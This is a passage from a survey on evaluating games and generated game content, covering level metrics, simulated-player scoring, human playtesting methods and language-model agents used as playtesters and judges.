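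Measures based on counting can misjudge a level's difficulty. A statistical model that combined several measures predicted that one level would be the easiest, but it contained two carnivorous plants that emerge from pipes. One player died there, probably because the plants came as a surprise, and rated the difficulty 6 out of 7. The model predicted that another level would be the hardest because it had a dense group of enemies. However, one of the enemies was about to walk off a ledge, which left a clear way past, and a player rated the level 2.

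A measure can also predict ratings for a reason unrelated to its name. In the same study, people preferred the look of levels that scored as less symmetrical. An empty level gets a perfect symmetry score, and the score tends to fall as objects are added, so it was mostly measuring how full the level was. When earlier researchers compared levels containing the same objects, people thought the symmetrical ones looked better. A generator trained to lower the symmetry score could therefore learn to add unnecessary objects.

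Using the number of enemies as a target would be just as risky. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 1,000 candidates, a correlation of 0.42 would give a gain of about 1.4 standard deviations, but the chosen level would simply be the one with the most enemies. No level in the study had more than 15, so the ratings cannot show when additional enemies stop being fun. Summerville and colleagues say they intend their measures to guide generators, not to replace player studies.

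### From Mario to Minecraft

*Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation* (Hervé and Salge, 2021) tested whether such measures carry over to a more complex artifact. Minecraft players build with blocks in a three-dimensional world, and entrants in an annual competition write programs that generate villages suited to unfamiliar terrain. Between 8 and 11 judges a year had scored the entries for adaptation to the terrain, function, narrative (how well the village suggests a story) and appearance. Hervé and Salge ran ten of the entries on the same 20 sites, averaged each measure for each entry, and compared the averages with the judges' scores.

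Only five of about 70 correlations met Hervé and Salge's standard for statistical significance (p below 0.01). The share of functional blocks, such as beds and chests, correlated with the function score at 0.85 and with the overall score at 0.84, and the share of food-related blocks correlated similarly with both. The number of different block types correlated with the narrative score at 0.81. Linearity and density, which Hervé and Salge had adapted from platform games, correlated weakly with all the scores and varied so much from site to site that they barely distinguished one generator from another.

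Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average in 70 comparisons, so five is more than chance would usually produce. But these are not five separate findings, because the function score is part of the overall score and villages with many functional blocks also tend to have more food. The missing correlations are equally uncertain, because with only ten generators a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to count as significant. No measure reached that level for appearance, but the share of light-emitting blocks came close at 0.73. The judges had also seen different sites from the ones Hervé and Salge measured.

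In both the Mario and Minecraft results, counts of things players can use or fight did better than measures of a level's shape. Such counts depend on knowledge of the particular game, since somebody has to decide which blocks are functional. They also make poor targets for a generator. Hervé and Salge point out that nobody would want a village with as many lamps as possible, and that Minecraft has no equivalent of the playability check to keep a generator within reasonable limits. *Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons*, a 2025 paper on judging complex game content, finds that the search for measures that work across games is still open. It describes the correlations found between common measures and players' experience as few and weak, which fits the 2015 study better than the 2017 one.

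### A shared set of problems

*The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues, 2025) responds to the complaint that researchers rarely test their generators on the same task. It presents 12 problems, including Mario levels, block-pushing puzzles, dungeons and rules for simple arcade games. The benchmark scores a batch of artifacts from each generator on three percentages. *Quality* is the share that meet the problem's requirements, *diversity* is the share that differ enough from the others, and *controllability* is the share that match a request, such as a given number of enemies. For mazes, the criteria might be a solution of at least 20 steps, solutions that differ by at least five moves, and a solution of exactly the length requested.

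Khalifa and colleagues ran three simple search methods for 200 rounds each. A genetic algorithm, which combines and alters its best candidates, ended with at least one artifact that met the quality requirements in 224 of 360 runs, compared with 32 for random search. No method produced a passing Mario level. Passing arcade rules were so easy to find that even random search filled its final set of 100 with them. But the genetic algorithm ended every run on that problem with only one rule set that counted as distinct, even when diversity was part of its goal.

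The benchmark also reports how close each artifact came to passing, a number that developers can use to train a generator. Functional checklists for complete AI-made games, which a later section covers, are similar, while balance scores require programs that play many matches. Khalifa and colleagues caution that a perfect result would show only that a generator suits the hypothetical player assumed in the benchmark's tests, which for Mario is an A* program.

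## Programs that play the game

A program that plays a level can measure what counting its enemies cannot: who wins, how long a match lasts and which moves decide it. The programs in this section choose their moves by search or have trained on the particular game. (A later section covers language models as players.)

Researchers often use *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) to play a game nobody has seen before. From the current position, the program plays out many continuations, partly at random, and records how often each first move leads to a win. It then spends most of its remaining time on the moves that look best. MCTS needs only the rules of the game, and it plays better with more computing time.

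### Learning as a measure of fun

In *An Experiment in Automatic Game Design* (2008), Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber generated rules for simple arcade games and scored them by how well a program could learn to play. Togelius explained on his blog that a novice should not be able to win a good game, but should improve with practice and eventually win. The idea draws on a book by the game designer Raph Koster, who regards fun as a form of learning, and on Schmidhuber's work on curiosity.

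The scoring had two stages. First, a program made random moves. If it could win that way, the game scored badly because there was nothing to learn. Otherwise, a second program trained on the game, and the score depended on how well it learned to play.

Koster, in *Researchers work on procedural fun*, pointed out that the highest-scoring games were the easiest to win, while the fun ones would lie somewhere between easy and impossible. A score based on the final result cannot distinguish a game that a program masters in ten attempts from one that takes it 10,000. Measuring the whole learning curve would help, but a program's curve may be very different from a person's. The program that taught itself 7 Wonders Duel was very slow to find the science strategy, which is fairly obvious to anyone who reads the cards.

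Some evidence from human players supports Ludi's measurements. Ludi bred 1,389 valid games from 79 existing ones, and 19 of the new games were playable. Browne reports a good correlation between the program's measurements of these games and players' rankings, but 19 games are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If the observed correlation were 0.7, for example, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.88.

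### One scoring function in full

Ludi judged positions with functions that Browne had built for a fairly narrow family of games. Todd, Piette and colleagues (2024), in *GAVEL*, wanted to generate a much wider range of board games, so they needed a score that works for any rules. Their system starts from 14 existing games. A language model rewrites parts of the rules, and the system keeps the best version it has found of each type of game. It scores every new game as follows:

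1. A game whose rules contain errors that stop it from compiling scores −3. One that compiles but cannot be played, perhaps because nobody has any pieces, scores −2.
2. Programs that move at random play 100 matches. The game scores −1 if the two sides' win rates differ by more than 50 percentage points, or if fewer than half of all positions offer a choice of moves.
3. Two copies of MCTS play ten matches, with a quarter of a second per move. Any match that reaches 50 moves per player counts as a draw. MCTS also plays ten matches against a random player.
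4. These matches supply six measures between 0 and 1, and the score is their harmonic mean, which is six divided by the sum of 1/x for each measure x.

The second step uses random matches to save time. A set of workshop slides on Ludii, the software that runs these games, describes random play as a fast way to discard badly flawed rules but says it gives little insight into quality.

An invented game might produce these results:

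| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | 1 minus the difference between the players' win rates | 0.70 |
| Decisiveness | Share of matches that are not draws | 0.90 |
| Completion | Share of matches that reach an end | 1.00 |
| Agency | Share of turns with more than one legal move | 0.95 |
| Coverage | Share of the board's spaces that a piece occupies at some point | 0.60 |
| Strategic depth | Share of matches that MCTS wins against a random player | 1.00 |

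The harmonic mean is 0.83. If play touched only 5% of the board, the score would fall to 0.23, while the ordinary average would still be 0.77. Todd and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because one terrible feature can ruin an otherwise fine game.

But a game of pure luck can still score well under this formula. If a coin toss decided the winner, MCTS would beat a random player about half the time, giving the game a depth of 0.5. With perfect results on the other five measures, it would score 0.86. *Ludax* (2025), a system for running board games quickly on graphics processors, applied a similar score to the games supplied with it and found a median of 0.69.

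Ten matches also give a noisy measurement. In a perfectly fair game without draws, the two sides' win rates over ten matches differ by 25 percentage points on average, so the average balance score would be 0.75 instead of 1. Selecting the highest-scoring games from thousands of generated ones will therefore favor those with lucky matches, an effect known as the winner's curse.

Across three runs, GAVEL finished with an average of 107 games that scored above 0.5. Todd and colleagues call their criteria minimal and say that meeting them is far from enough to show that a game is interesting. People who knew the existing games well played the promising new ones and picked the best. One was YavaGo, a descendant of Yavalath in which five in a row wins, four in a row loses, and surrounding the opponent's pieces captures them, as in Go. The score does not detect one common fault, a rule that never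 comes into play, such as dice that nobody rolls.

### Whether stronger players win

GAVEL's test of depth requires only that a searching program beat a random one. *MORTAR* (Nasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer version. Its system generates code for new game mechanics, builds small games around them, and has five players of known strength play each game. Three run MCTS with 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 rounds of search, the fourth moves at random, and the fifth does nothing.

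Five players form ten pairs. If C pairs finish in the expected order and D in the reverse order, the score is

τ = (C − D) / 10.

The score is Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. The game AllyCraft scored 0.8 because only one pair was out of order. The player that did nothing finished ahead of the one that moved at random, whose moves had lost it points. TreasureHunt scored 0.4, which corresponds to three reversed pairs.

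Ten people then compared six of the games in pairs, with the option of choosing both or neither.

| Pair of games | τ | People who found it more fun |
|---|---|---|
| HuntBreakout / TreasureHunt | 0.5 / 0.4 | 7 / 1 |
| AllyCraft / CrystalCavernsCommander | 0.8 / 0.3 | 6 / 3 |
| MagneticProwess / HeroHunt | 0.6 / 0.3 | 4 / 5 |

Nasir and colleagues see a general correlation between τ and people's preferences, with the third pair as an exception. This is very weak evidence, because coin flips would match people's preferences in at least two of the three pairs half the time. The pair with the smallest difference in τ also had the largest difference in preference.

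How well a game ranks players by skill is probably only loosely connected to how much people enjoy it. A contest in multiplying eight-digit numbers would rank players correctly every time, but few people would want to play it again. The three strongest players in MORTAR differ only in how much they calculate, so its score could miss the depth of a game that rewards bluffing or reading an opponent. The score is more useful for rejecting games in which nothing a player does matters.

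### What a restriction costs

Comparing the two sides' win rates covers only one kind of balance. A designer may also want to know how much a particular move matters or how much planning ahead helps. How often players use a move is a poor measure of its importance. Chess players move the king much less often than the knights, but a player who could never move the king would soon lose.

Jaffe, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play*, proposed a more direct test. Two equally capable programs play each other, but one of them may not use a certain move, or can look only one turn ahead. The other knows about the restriction and exploits it. In a symmetrical game each would normally win half the time, counting a tie as half a win, so the drop in the restricted program's win rate below 50% measures how much the restriction hurts it.

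In the circle of three strategies from the section on mathematics, for example, A beats B 80% of the time after the designer strengthened A, while B still beats C and C still beats A 60% of the time. Suppose one player can't use C and plays A with probability p and B otherwise. This player wins 0.2 + 0.3p of games against A and 0.6 − 0.2p against C. The opponent has no reason to choose B, which does worse than A here. The opponent will pick whichever of A and C gives the restricted player the lower win rate, so the restricted player does best by making the two rates equal. They are equal at p = 0.8, where the win rate is 44%. The same calculation works when A or B is banned instead.

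| Forbidden strategy | Its share at equilibrium | Best win rate without it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 44% | 6 points |
| B | 20% | 48% | 2 points |
| C | 60% | 44% | 6 points |

At equilibrium, players choose strategy C three times as often as strategy A, but losing either one hurts a player equally. They choose A and B equally often, although losing A hurts three times as much as losing B. A designer who judged the strategies' importance only by how often people used them would get both comparisons wrong.

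Jaffe and colleagues tried the method on a card game that teaches fractions, in which players compete with red, green and blue monsters. In one version, a player who could not use green won 13.5% of games, compared with 7.4% without blue and 7.8% without red, so green was too weak. In another, a player who considered only the current round won 3.4%, which seemed too harsh on beginners. After about twenty versions, they had one they thought was ready for people to try, in which such a player won 8.0%.

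The method does not set a target for the figure. Jaffe and colleagues decided themselves that 3.4% was too low and 8.0% acceptable, partly from experience with the tool. Their programs also played perfectly, which is possible only in small games. A restriction that greatly weakens a perfect player may have little effect on an ordinary player who seldom uses the restricted move.

### Levels balanced by a program

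Rupp, Puddu and colleagues (2024), in *It might be balanced, but is it actually good?*, tested whether people notice when a program has balanced a level. They used a survival game in which two players compete for food and water on a map of 36 squares. A player wins by being the first to collect five pieces of food or by outliving the other. A program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) swapped squares until two identical scripted players won equally often.

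The researchers collected 71 complete responses. Each participant played two versions of a level, one balanced and one not, in random order and without knowing which was which. The opponent was always a scripted player. After each version, participants rated the food, the water and the ease of movement, both for themselves and for their opponent, on five-point scales where the midpoint meant the right amount.

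Four pairs of levels and six questions gave 24 comparisons. Nine showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about one. In the balanced version, the median rating was closer to the midpoint in four of the nine, further away in two, and the same in three.

The clearest success came from swapping one water square, after which players' typical rating of their own water supply went from clearly too little to about right. In another pair, participants thought balancing had made movement even easier for their opponent, who could already move easily. Rupp and colleagues point out that this at least matched how participants rated their own movement.

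In the fourth pair, the program had altered a balanced level until one scripted player won every simulated match. Answers from the 12 people who played the pair did not differ significantly between the two levels on any of the six questions. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference, but the other scripted player's win rate had fallen as far as it could, from 50% to 0%.

Rupp and colleagues suggest that computed and perceived balance differed because their scripted players always go for the nearest food and never learn, while people adjust after the first match. Participants also played against a script instead of an equal opponent, and the questions covered the components of balance but not the chance of winning. Shields and colleagues found a similar gap in their fighting games.

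### Playing more like people

A program that doesn't play like people can mislead a designer by using strategies that people don't use or by missing ones that they do. Making the program stronger solves neither problem. Jaffe's dissertation, *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods*, argues that variety among players is the main source of depth in many games, and a single expert program doesn't provide that variety.

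One remedy is to build several simulated players with different goals. Christoffer Holmgård and colleagues did this for a small dungeon game in *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics* (2019). One *procedural persona* heads for the exit, another hunts monsters and another collects treasure. All of them use tree search, but each has a separately evolved rule for choosing which line of play to explore next. Running them through the same level shows a designer what each kind of player would encounter, but not how many players of each kind there will be or whether real treasure hunters would behave like the simulated one.

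Another remedy is to copy real players. In *Human-Like Playtesting with Deep Learning* (2018), Stefan Freyr Gudmundsson and colleagues at King, the company behind Candy Crush Saga, trained a neural network on records of real games to predict the move a person would make in a given position. The network played new levels, and they used its results to predict how hard people would find them. These predictions correlated more closely with the levels' actual average difficulty than MCTS predictions did, and took a fraction of the computing time.

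King's method suits a game that adds new levels to thousands of old ones. It is much less useful for a newly generated game, which has no players to copy. It also predicts only an average, and a level that half of players pass easily and half find impossible can have the same average as one that everybody passes on the second try.

A program that imitates players imperfectly can still be informative if its errors are consistent. Shaghayegh Roohi and colleagues, in *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players* (2021), found that a program's best attempts at a level could predict people's pass rates better than its average attempts did. The program did not need to pass as often as people, as long as it struggled with the same levels. However, a designer needs pass rates from real players to discover such a relationship.

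The survey by Luo and colleagues lists representative automated testing among the less established uses of AI in games.

### Searching for exploits

Playing unlike people can help a program find exploits, because the one player who finds an exploit may be far more persistent than any tester a studio could hire. Jörg Denzinger and colleagues had a program search for short, powerful sequences of actions in the football game FIFA, and it found a way to score consistently from corner kicks.

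Programs that play only to win tend to settle on one good route and leave the rest of the game unexplored. Testing programs therefore often receive a reward for exploring. In *curiosity-driven* testing, the reward is high when the program reaches a new situation and shrinks as that situation becomes familiar, so the program keeps looking for new ones. *Coverage* is the share of the game's possible situations or locations that testing has reached.

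At Electronic Arts, Camilo Gordillo and colleagues used this approach in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). Their programs learned to navigate a complex three-dimensional map on which earlier exploration methods had done poorly. Developers could then see where the programs had been and spot places that no player should be able to reach or leave.

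A program driven only by curiosity can waste time in parts of a map that don't matter. In a 2022 follow-up, Alessandro Sestini and colleagues had an expert demonstrate a route and rewarded the program for exploring near it. The program found more bugs and covered more ground than the methods they compared it with.

*Wuji* (2019), by Yan Zheng and colleagues, rewarded programs both for making progress in a game and for exploring it. Progress matters because some bugs appear only after a player has completed difficult tasks. In two commercial games, Wuji found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed.

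When a program finds an exploit, a developer can confirm it by replaying the recorded moves, however strangely the program played. Replaying moves can't confirm a prediction about balance or difficulty, whose accuracy depends on how closely the program's play resembles people's. The objection that programs don't play like people is therefore much stronger against these predictions than against exploit searches.

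Programs miss some things that people find. Luo and colleagues cite research in which automated and human testers exposed different behaviors and defects. A curiosity-driven program may walk through a wall, and the defect will go unnoticed unless somebody has written a check for it or looks at the recording. Testing with a program that plays alone will not reveal that two friends can take turns losing to each other to collect a reward for winning. A search that finds nothing rules out only the problems the program was strong enough to find, as Yavalath's winning line showed.

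## Playtests with small groups of people

Studios recruit a small group of newcomers and watch them play to find out whether they understand the game and enjoy it. Studios can use simulated players to estimate which side will win, but not to learn whether the game confuses or bores people.

### How a studio runs a test

Davis, Steury and Pagulayan (2005), in *A survey method for assessing perceptions of a game*, describe two kinds of test at Microsoft. In a *usability test*, a researcher watches about eight people play and notes where they get stuck. In a *survey playtest*, 25 to 35 people play and then answer questions. The survey playtest has four steps:

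1. Researchers recruit people who match the game's intended audience. For a basketball game, they might look for people who have played other basketball games but not this one. A questionnaire on arrival confirms that each person qualifies.
2. Participants sit at identical equipment, wear headphones and can't see each other's screens. Moderators tell them to play as they would at home and then leave them alone.
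3. After about an hour, participants rate the fun, pace, controls, graphics and sound, and write down what they liked and disliked.
4. Researchers compare the ratings with those of similar games or earlier versions. Designers change whatever scored badly, and a new group tests the result.

Designers need the comparison to interpret a rating. If 70% of participants like the way the characters move, designers can't tell whether that is good without knowing how other games score. With 30 participants, the percentage of all players who like it could also plausibly be from 51% to 85%.

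In a survey playtest of the combat game Brute Force, players spent much longer on the second mission than the designers had intended, and found it too long and restricting. The designers shortened it so that players would reach the later missions sooner. A second group rated the new version more fun.

A usability test of the shooting game Halo revealed a problem that a simulated player would probably have missed. Novices shot enemies from far away, which worked, but the designers had built the mission to be most fun at close range. The designers changed the aiming marker so that it turned red only when the player was near an enemy, and made distant enemies run for cover when shot at. In follow-up tests, players moved closer and seemed to enjoy the game more.

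In a survey playtest, nobody records the session or asks follow-up questions, so a low rating may remain unexplained. A usability test is better at revealing causes, but if two of eight people fail a mission, the failure rate among all players could be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. Running 30 two-hour usability sessions would take 60 hours, while a survey playtest with 30 people takes only a few hours.

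### Changing the game between participants

In *rapid iterative testing and evaluation* (RITE), the team changes the game as soon as it understands a problem, sometimes after watching only one person, whereas in a conventional usability test everyone plays the same version. *Using the RITE method to improve products* (Medlock, Wixon and colleagues, 2002) describes how a team used the method on the tutorial of Age of Empires II, a strategy game about gathering resources and commanding armies.

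Before the first session, the team listed what every player had to be able to do by the end, such as moving units and constructing buildings. At least one developer attended each session, and afterward the team sorted the problems it had seen. If the cause was obvious, the team fixed the problem before the next participant played, or started on the fix at once if it would take longer. When the cause was unclear, or the test itself might have created the problem, the team watched more people before changing anything.

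The 16 participants had never played a game of this type. The tutorial told the first participant to chop down trees, but no trees were visible on the screen. The team put some in view and added instructions for finding others, and none of the next 15 people had the same trouble. Over six revisions, the team fixed 30 of the 31 problems it found.

The team had to redo 6 of its 36 fixes. In one case, the tutorial told players to "Train 5 Swordsmen", and they tried to turn their villagers into soldiers, although the two were unrelated. After six of eight participants had made this mistake, the team blamed inconsistent wording, since the game used "create" elsewhere, and changed every instruction to "train". The next participant made the same mistake. The team then switched to "create", and the remaining seven participants had no difficulty. If testing had ended with a list of recommendations,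 the team might not have discovered that these fixes had failed.

Six people played after the last revision, and none of the corrected problems returned. Medlock and colleagues calculate that the team was at least 88% likely to have fixed problems that affect 30% of players, and 47% likely for those that affect 10%. These figures are actually the chances that six people would reveal such a problem if it were still there. The chance that a fix worked also depends on how promising it was beforehand. Six sessions without a recurrence are compatible with a problem that still affects up to 39% of players, and Medlock and colleagues warn that the method can miss important problems that occur less often.

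### Linking events to reactions

Researchers can easily watch every participant play a tutorial, but they can't watch all the play that a long game produces. Microsoft's researchers developed a method called *Tracking Real-Time User Experience* (TRUE) that helps them decide which parts to examine. The game logs events, shows players short questions as they play, and links the logs and answers to a video of the session. The answers and video help explain why players did what the logs record.

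Suppose 20 of 30 players die on the same bridge. If they say they were frustrated, a researcher can watch the video of each death and might find that none of them noticed the sniper on the roof. If they say they enjoyed the challenge, the designer may leave the bridge as it is.

Microsoft's tests of Halo 3 combined similar kinds of evidence. According to Neuroscience Marketing's *Halo 3*, which quotes a Wired article, researchers used a box to interrupt some players every few minutes and ask how engaged, interested or frustrated they were. Players also described their thoughts aloud, and researchers collected statistics on locations, weapons and vehicles. Interrupting players could reduce the engagement the researchers were trying to measure.

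Logs and direct viewing also complemented each other in the public test of Halo 5. Microsoft's *The high-tech research behind making Halo 5* reports that players were winning a supposedly rare medal every few minutes. The medal was for catching a weapon they had launched into the air with a grenade. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Research joins 343 Industries on the hunt for Halo 5's bugs*, the developers watched matches in which players received the medal and saw that a weapon only had to be within range of the explosion to qualify. They then fixed the bug.

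### What questionnaires measure

Questions during play have to be brief, so researchers often use a longer questionnaire afterward. The *Player Experience of Need Satisfaction* (PENS) asks whether a game made players feel capable, free to choose and connected to others. It also asks how absorbing the game was and how natural the controls felt. The *Game Experience Questionnaire* (GEQ) asks about feelings such as immersion, tension and challenge.

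The *Player Experience Inventory* (PXI) follows the distinction between dynamics and aesthetics from the MDA framework. Vanden Abeele, Mekler and colleagues, in *Design and Preliminary Validation of The Player Experience Inventory*, developed it with advice from 64 experts. It covers ten qualities, which *Can You Keep Calm?* (2025), a study of a game that responds to the player's heart rate, lists in two groups:

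| Immediate effects of the design | Psychological and social effects |
|---|---|
| Ease of control | Mastery |
| Challenge | Curiosity |
| Progress feedback | Immersion |
| Goals and rules | Autonomy |
| Audiovisual appeal | Meaning |

Players rate three statements about each quality from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) quotes one of the statements about control, "I thought the game was easy to control".

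A questionnaire meant to measure ten qualities should produce ten distinguishable scores. Researchers check whether answers about the same quality rise and fall together, and whether they differ from answers about other qualities. In *Development and validation of the player experience inventory*, Vanden Abeele, Spiel and colleagues found support for the Player Experience Inventory (PXI) in answers from 529 players. In *Independent validation of the Player Experience Inventory*, Perrig, Scharowski and colleagues (2024) tested it on 1,518 players and got mostly favorable results, but found problems with the immersion questions. Ten separate qualities fitted the answers best, or eleven if researchers also asked about enjoyment.

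Another questionnaire, the UPEQ, did less well when Kayser, Perrig and Brühlmann (2021) gave it to 369 players of the online game League of Legends. They found weaknesses in its division into three qualities and proposed six or seven instead. A studio that relies on the original three scores may therefore be averaging qualities that players experience separately.

The same concern applies to adding all the scores into one total. *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to build a shooting game, Fusepoint, over 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing. Its playtest used the full PXI but calculated no overall score, because the PXI's validation with 1,518 players did not support one. A total could also hide that a revision improved the graphics but made the controls worse.

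Even a well-validated questionnaire needs enough respondents. Suppose ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 30 people play each of two versions. The comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.1 points, but it will often miss smaller improvements. These validation results also don't show that people who rate a game highly will return to it.

### One person for each generated game

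Recruiting 30 people for every game is impractical when a generator produces hundreds. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used one person at a time. Its platform compares AI models with people on simplified versions of popular games. A language model wrote 100 of these games and repaired them until they passed automated tests. A person then played each game and described its problems in ordinary language, and the language model revised the code. This continued until the person judged the game playable, engaging and close enough to the original.

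Each step took about two minutes, and a game needed 4.7 steps on average, so refining one game took a little over nine minutes. The whole process, including generation, took about half an hour per game. Refining 10,000 games this way would still take nearly 1,600 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person.

Like RITE, the process tests each correction quickly, but with the same player each time. By the fifth version, that player knows the controls and may no longer notice an instruction that would confuse a newcomer. They are also judging changes they requested.

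New players came later. Ying and colleagues had 106 people play ten games each for two minutes per game, then rate how fun and challenging each was from 0 to 100. On average, people found the games moderately fun and moderately challenging. Each game had only about 11 players, and two minutes is barely enough for a first impression. That was less of a problem here because the platform needed games that people could learn quickly, not ones that would keep them playing for months. (The next section covers larger studies in which people rate AI-made games.)

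### What a short test misses

Small playtests are best at finding problems that affect many players. Medlock and colleagues cite earlier research in which four or five participants were enough to find about 80% of the problems that each affected at least 31% of users. Confusing controls and missing instructions are often that common, but even fifty testers would almost certainly miss an exploit that only one player in 10,000 would find.

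Balance is hard to judge because participants are still learning. If one side wins 60% of matches among people in their first hour, that side may just be easier to learn. Experts may judge the current strategies better, but a small group can't show how the metagame will develop.

Davis and colleagues focus on the first hour of a game because people who dislike it may stop playing. They acknowledge that most playtests don't examine later play. Researchers can give participants a short tutorial and start them on a later mission, but these participants lack the skills, habits and boredom that someone might have after ten hours of play. Davis and colleagues were also experimenting with diaries in which people record their experiences as they advance through a game.

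### When testers know they are testing

People may behave differently when they know somebody is studying them. The game studio Valve (2009) told developers in a presentation that nothing beats watching people play, but it also warned that the sessions are artificial and could be biased in many ways. Someone who has agreed to play for an hour will probably do so, even if they would have quit after ten minutes at home. They may also try harder to understand the game, or rate it higher out of politeness.

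Experienced researchers can also misread playtest results. John Hopson, a former Microsoft researcher, wrote in Polygon about nearly killing the online system of Halo 2 "in the lab". Chris Kerr reported in Game Developer that Hopson had urged the studio, Bungie, to rethink how the game matched players with opponents. Bungie kept its design, and Halo 2 was the most popular game on Microsoft's online service for almost two years. Hopson concluded that his recommendation had been wrong, though the game's success doesn't prove that every concern was mistaken.

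A *beta test* partly addresses the artificial setting by letting people play an unfinished version at home. The studio chooses the players in a closed beta and admits anyone in an open beta. Players can choose when to play, whom to play with and when to stop. But they know the game is unfinished, and Davis and colleagues describe them as typically experts who volunteer hours of play for little reward. Their equipment and surroundings vary, and studios often collect their opinions unsystematically.

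Many betas are mainly technical tests. The design director of StarCraft II told Game Informer (2010) that its beta was meant to test servers and software stability as well as balance and gameplay. Bungie told GamesRadar+ that its main goal for the Halo 3 beta was to gather data on networks and infrastructure. In *Tech Preview 2 Outcomes*, Unyshek writes that the organizers of a later Halo Infinite test also put online services first, but they collected players' views through surveys and online discussions.

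A large beta can find problems that a laboratory test would almost certainly miss. In *2.7 Mil. Log on for Halo Game Beta Test*, wchung reports that more than 2.7 million people played the 2010 beta of Halo: Reach for a total of over 16 million hours. If one player in 10,000 stumbled on an exploit, about 270 people would find it. Participants played about six hours each on average, well beyond the first hour of a typical playtest. But the beta lasted only 18 days, too short to learn whether people would still want to play months later.

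## AI agents as testers and judges, checked against people

Some language models can now read a screen and press keys, so they can play a game they have never seen and describe what went wrong. Developers use them to test and grade generated games. So far, their judgments closely match people's on whether an enemy moves or a button works, but much less on how good the game is.

### How a language-model playtester works

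Play2Code, which Huang and colleagues published in May 2026, pairs two *agents*, language models that carry out a task through a series of actions. One writes a browser game and the other plays it. Each round has four steps:

1. The coding agent writes the game, along with a short guide to its controls and goal.
2. The playtester receives an image of the screen, decides what to do, and clicks or presses a key. It then looks at the next image and continues. It never sees the code.
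3. When it stops, the playtester writes a report on how far it got, what it tried and what failed. If the enemies stand still when they should patrol, for example, the report recommends checking what sets off the patrol.
4. The coding agent decides which recommendations to follow and revises the game.

The cycle ends when the playtester considers the game finished, or after five rounds. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, this costs about $17 per game, compared with $5 for a single attempt without testing.

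Huang and colleagues first checked whether such agents can play games. Three models and three people tried about 120 levels from 20 simple games. Given ten attempts at each level, the models passed 68% to 76% of the levels and the people passed 92%. The gap was widest in platform games, which require precisely timed jumps. The test left out faster action and shooting games because the models' delay in choosing moves would have distorted the results. When an AI playtester keeps missing a jump, developers can't be sure from its report whether the jump is too hard or the AI is too slow.

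An agent can also write a program that plays the game for it, as in Play2Evolve, the system described in *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development*. The paper compares this method on ten games with having the agent choose every move itself. When the agent chose every move, it triggered 84% of a list of gameplay events and used about a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per game. When it wrote programs, it triggered 80% with a fifth of the tokens. Adding notes from earlier tests raised this to 84% with slightly more tokens. These figures measure how much of a game the agent reached, not how many problems it noticed.

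### Agreement on visible behavior

Huang and colleagues also built PlaytestArena, a benchmark of 200 game requests, each with a list of behaviors that a correct game should show. The experts who wrote the lists included only behaviors that a player could observe, so they allowed "the spawn rate increases each wave" but not "the difficulty curve feels right". A separate agent running GPT-5.5 plays each finished game and marks every item pass or fail.

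Three people then played the games and marked the same items without seeing the agent's results. The agent agreed with people on 87.9% of items, and people agreed with each other on 91.4%. Judges can often agree by chance when most items have the same answer, so Huang and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 between the agent and people and 0.68 between people, so the agent was almost as good as another person for this kind of question.

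Games made by Play2Code passed 66.8% of the items on average, compared with 52.2% for games from OpenGame, a system that repeatedly runs and inspects its games but does not play them. Five graduate students then took over the AI playtester's role for 50 games. Their reports led to higher scores than the agent's in every round, especially the later ones, when they were still finding subtle faults that the agent tended to miss. The comparison used PlaytestArena's score, so it shows who was better at getting missing behaviors fixed, not whose games were more enjoyable.

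Different models also give different kinds of feedback as playtesters. Nearly half of Kimi K2.5's feedback concerned appearance, while GPT-5.4's was mostly about broken functions and unresponsive controls. A developer who tests with only one model therefore gets feedback weighted toward the kinds of problems that model tends to report.

### Judging a game from selected footage

*GameCraft-Bench*, published in June 2026, does not depend on how well the judge plays. Along with each game, the coding agent submits recordings of timed key presses and mouse movements that demonstrate it. The benchmark replays them, takes two images per second, and passes the images to GPT-5.5, which scores them against requirements that the coding agent has not seen. A game that does not start scores zero. Otherwise the score is

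0.15M + 0.35D + 0.15V + 0.35A,

where M stands for core mechanics, D for depth of content, V for how clearly the screen shows what is happening, and A for art and presentation.

When the researchers repeated the judgment ten times on the same images, the scores had a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. Consistent scores could still be wrong, though, and the comparison with people was small, covering games from three of the 15 genres, all made by one model. People gave these games 22.7 out of 100 on average, and the judge gave them 26.0. For idle games, which need little input from the player, the judge's scores were 8.8 points higher than people's. *GameCraft-Bench* does not claim to measure whether a game is fun.

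The score also depends on which recordings the coding agent submits. Play2Evolve tested this on a generated boxing game with seven recordings, keeping the judge's scores for each recording fixed and calculating the total for all 127 possible selections. The total ranged from 20.6 to 60.7, compared with 59.1 for the full set. Leaving out two training scenes raised the total, because the art score is averaged over the recordings and one of those scenes had scored poorly. In another case, the same dungeon game scored 49.4 with recordings made for an earlier version and 61.1 with new ones.

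The boxing game also had an exploit that let a player win in about ten seconds by throwing only jabs. None of the seven recordings showed it. Demonstrating an exploit in its own game doesn't help a coding agent get a high score, so this kind of evaluation will rarely reveal one.

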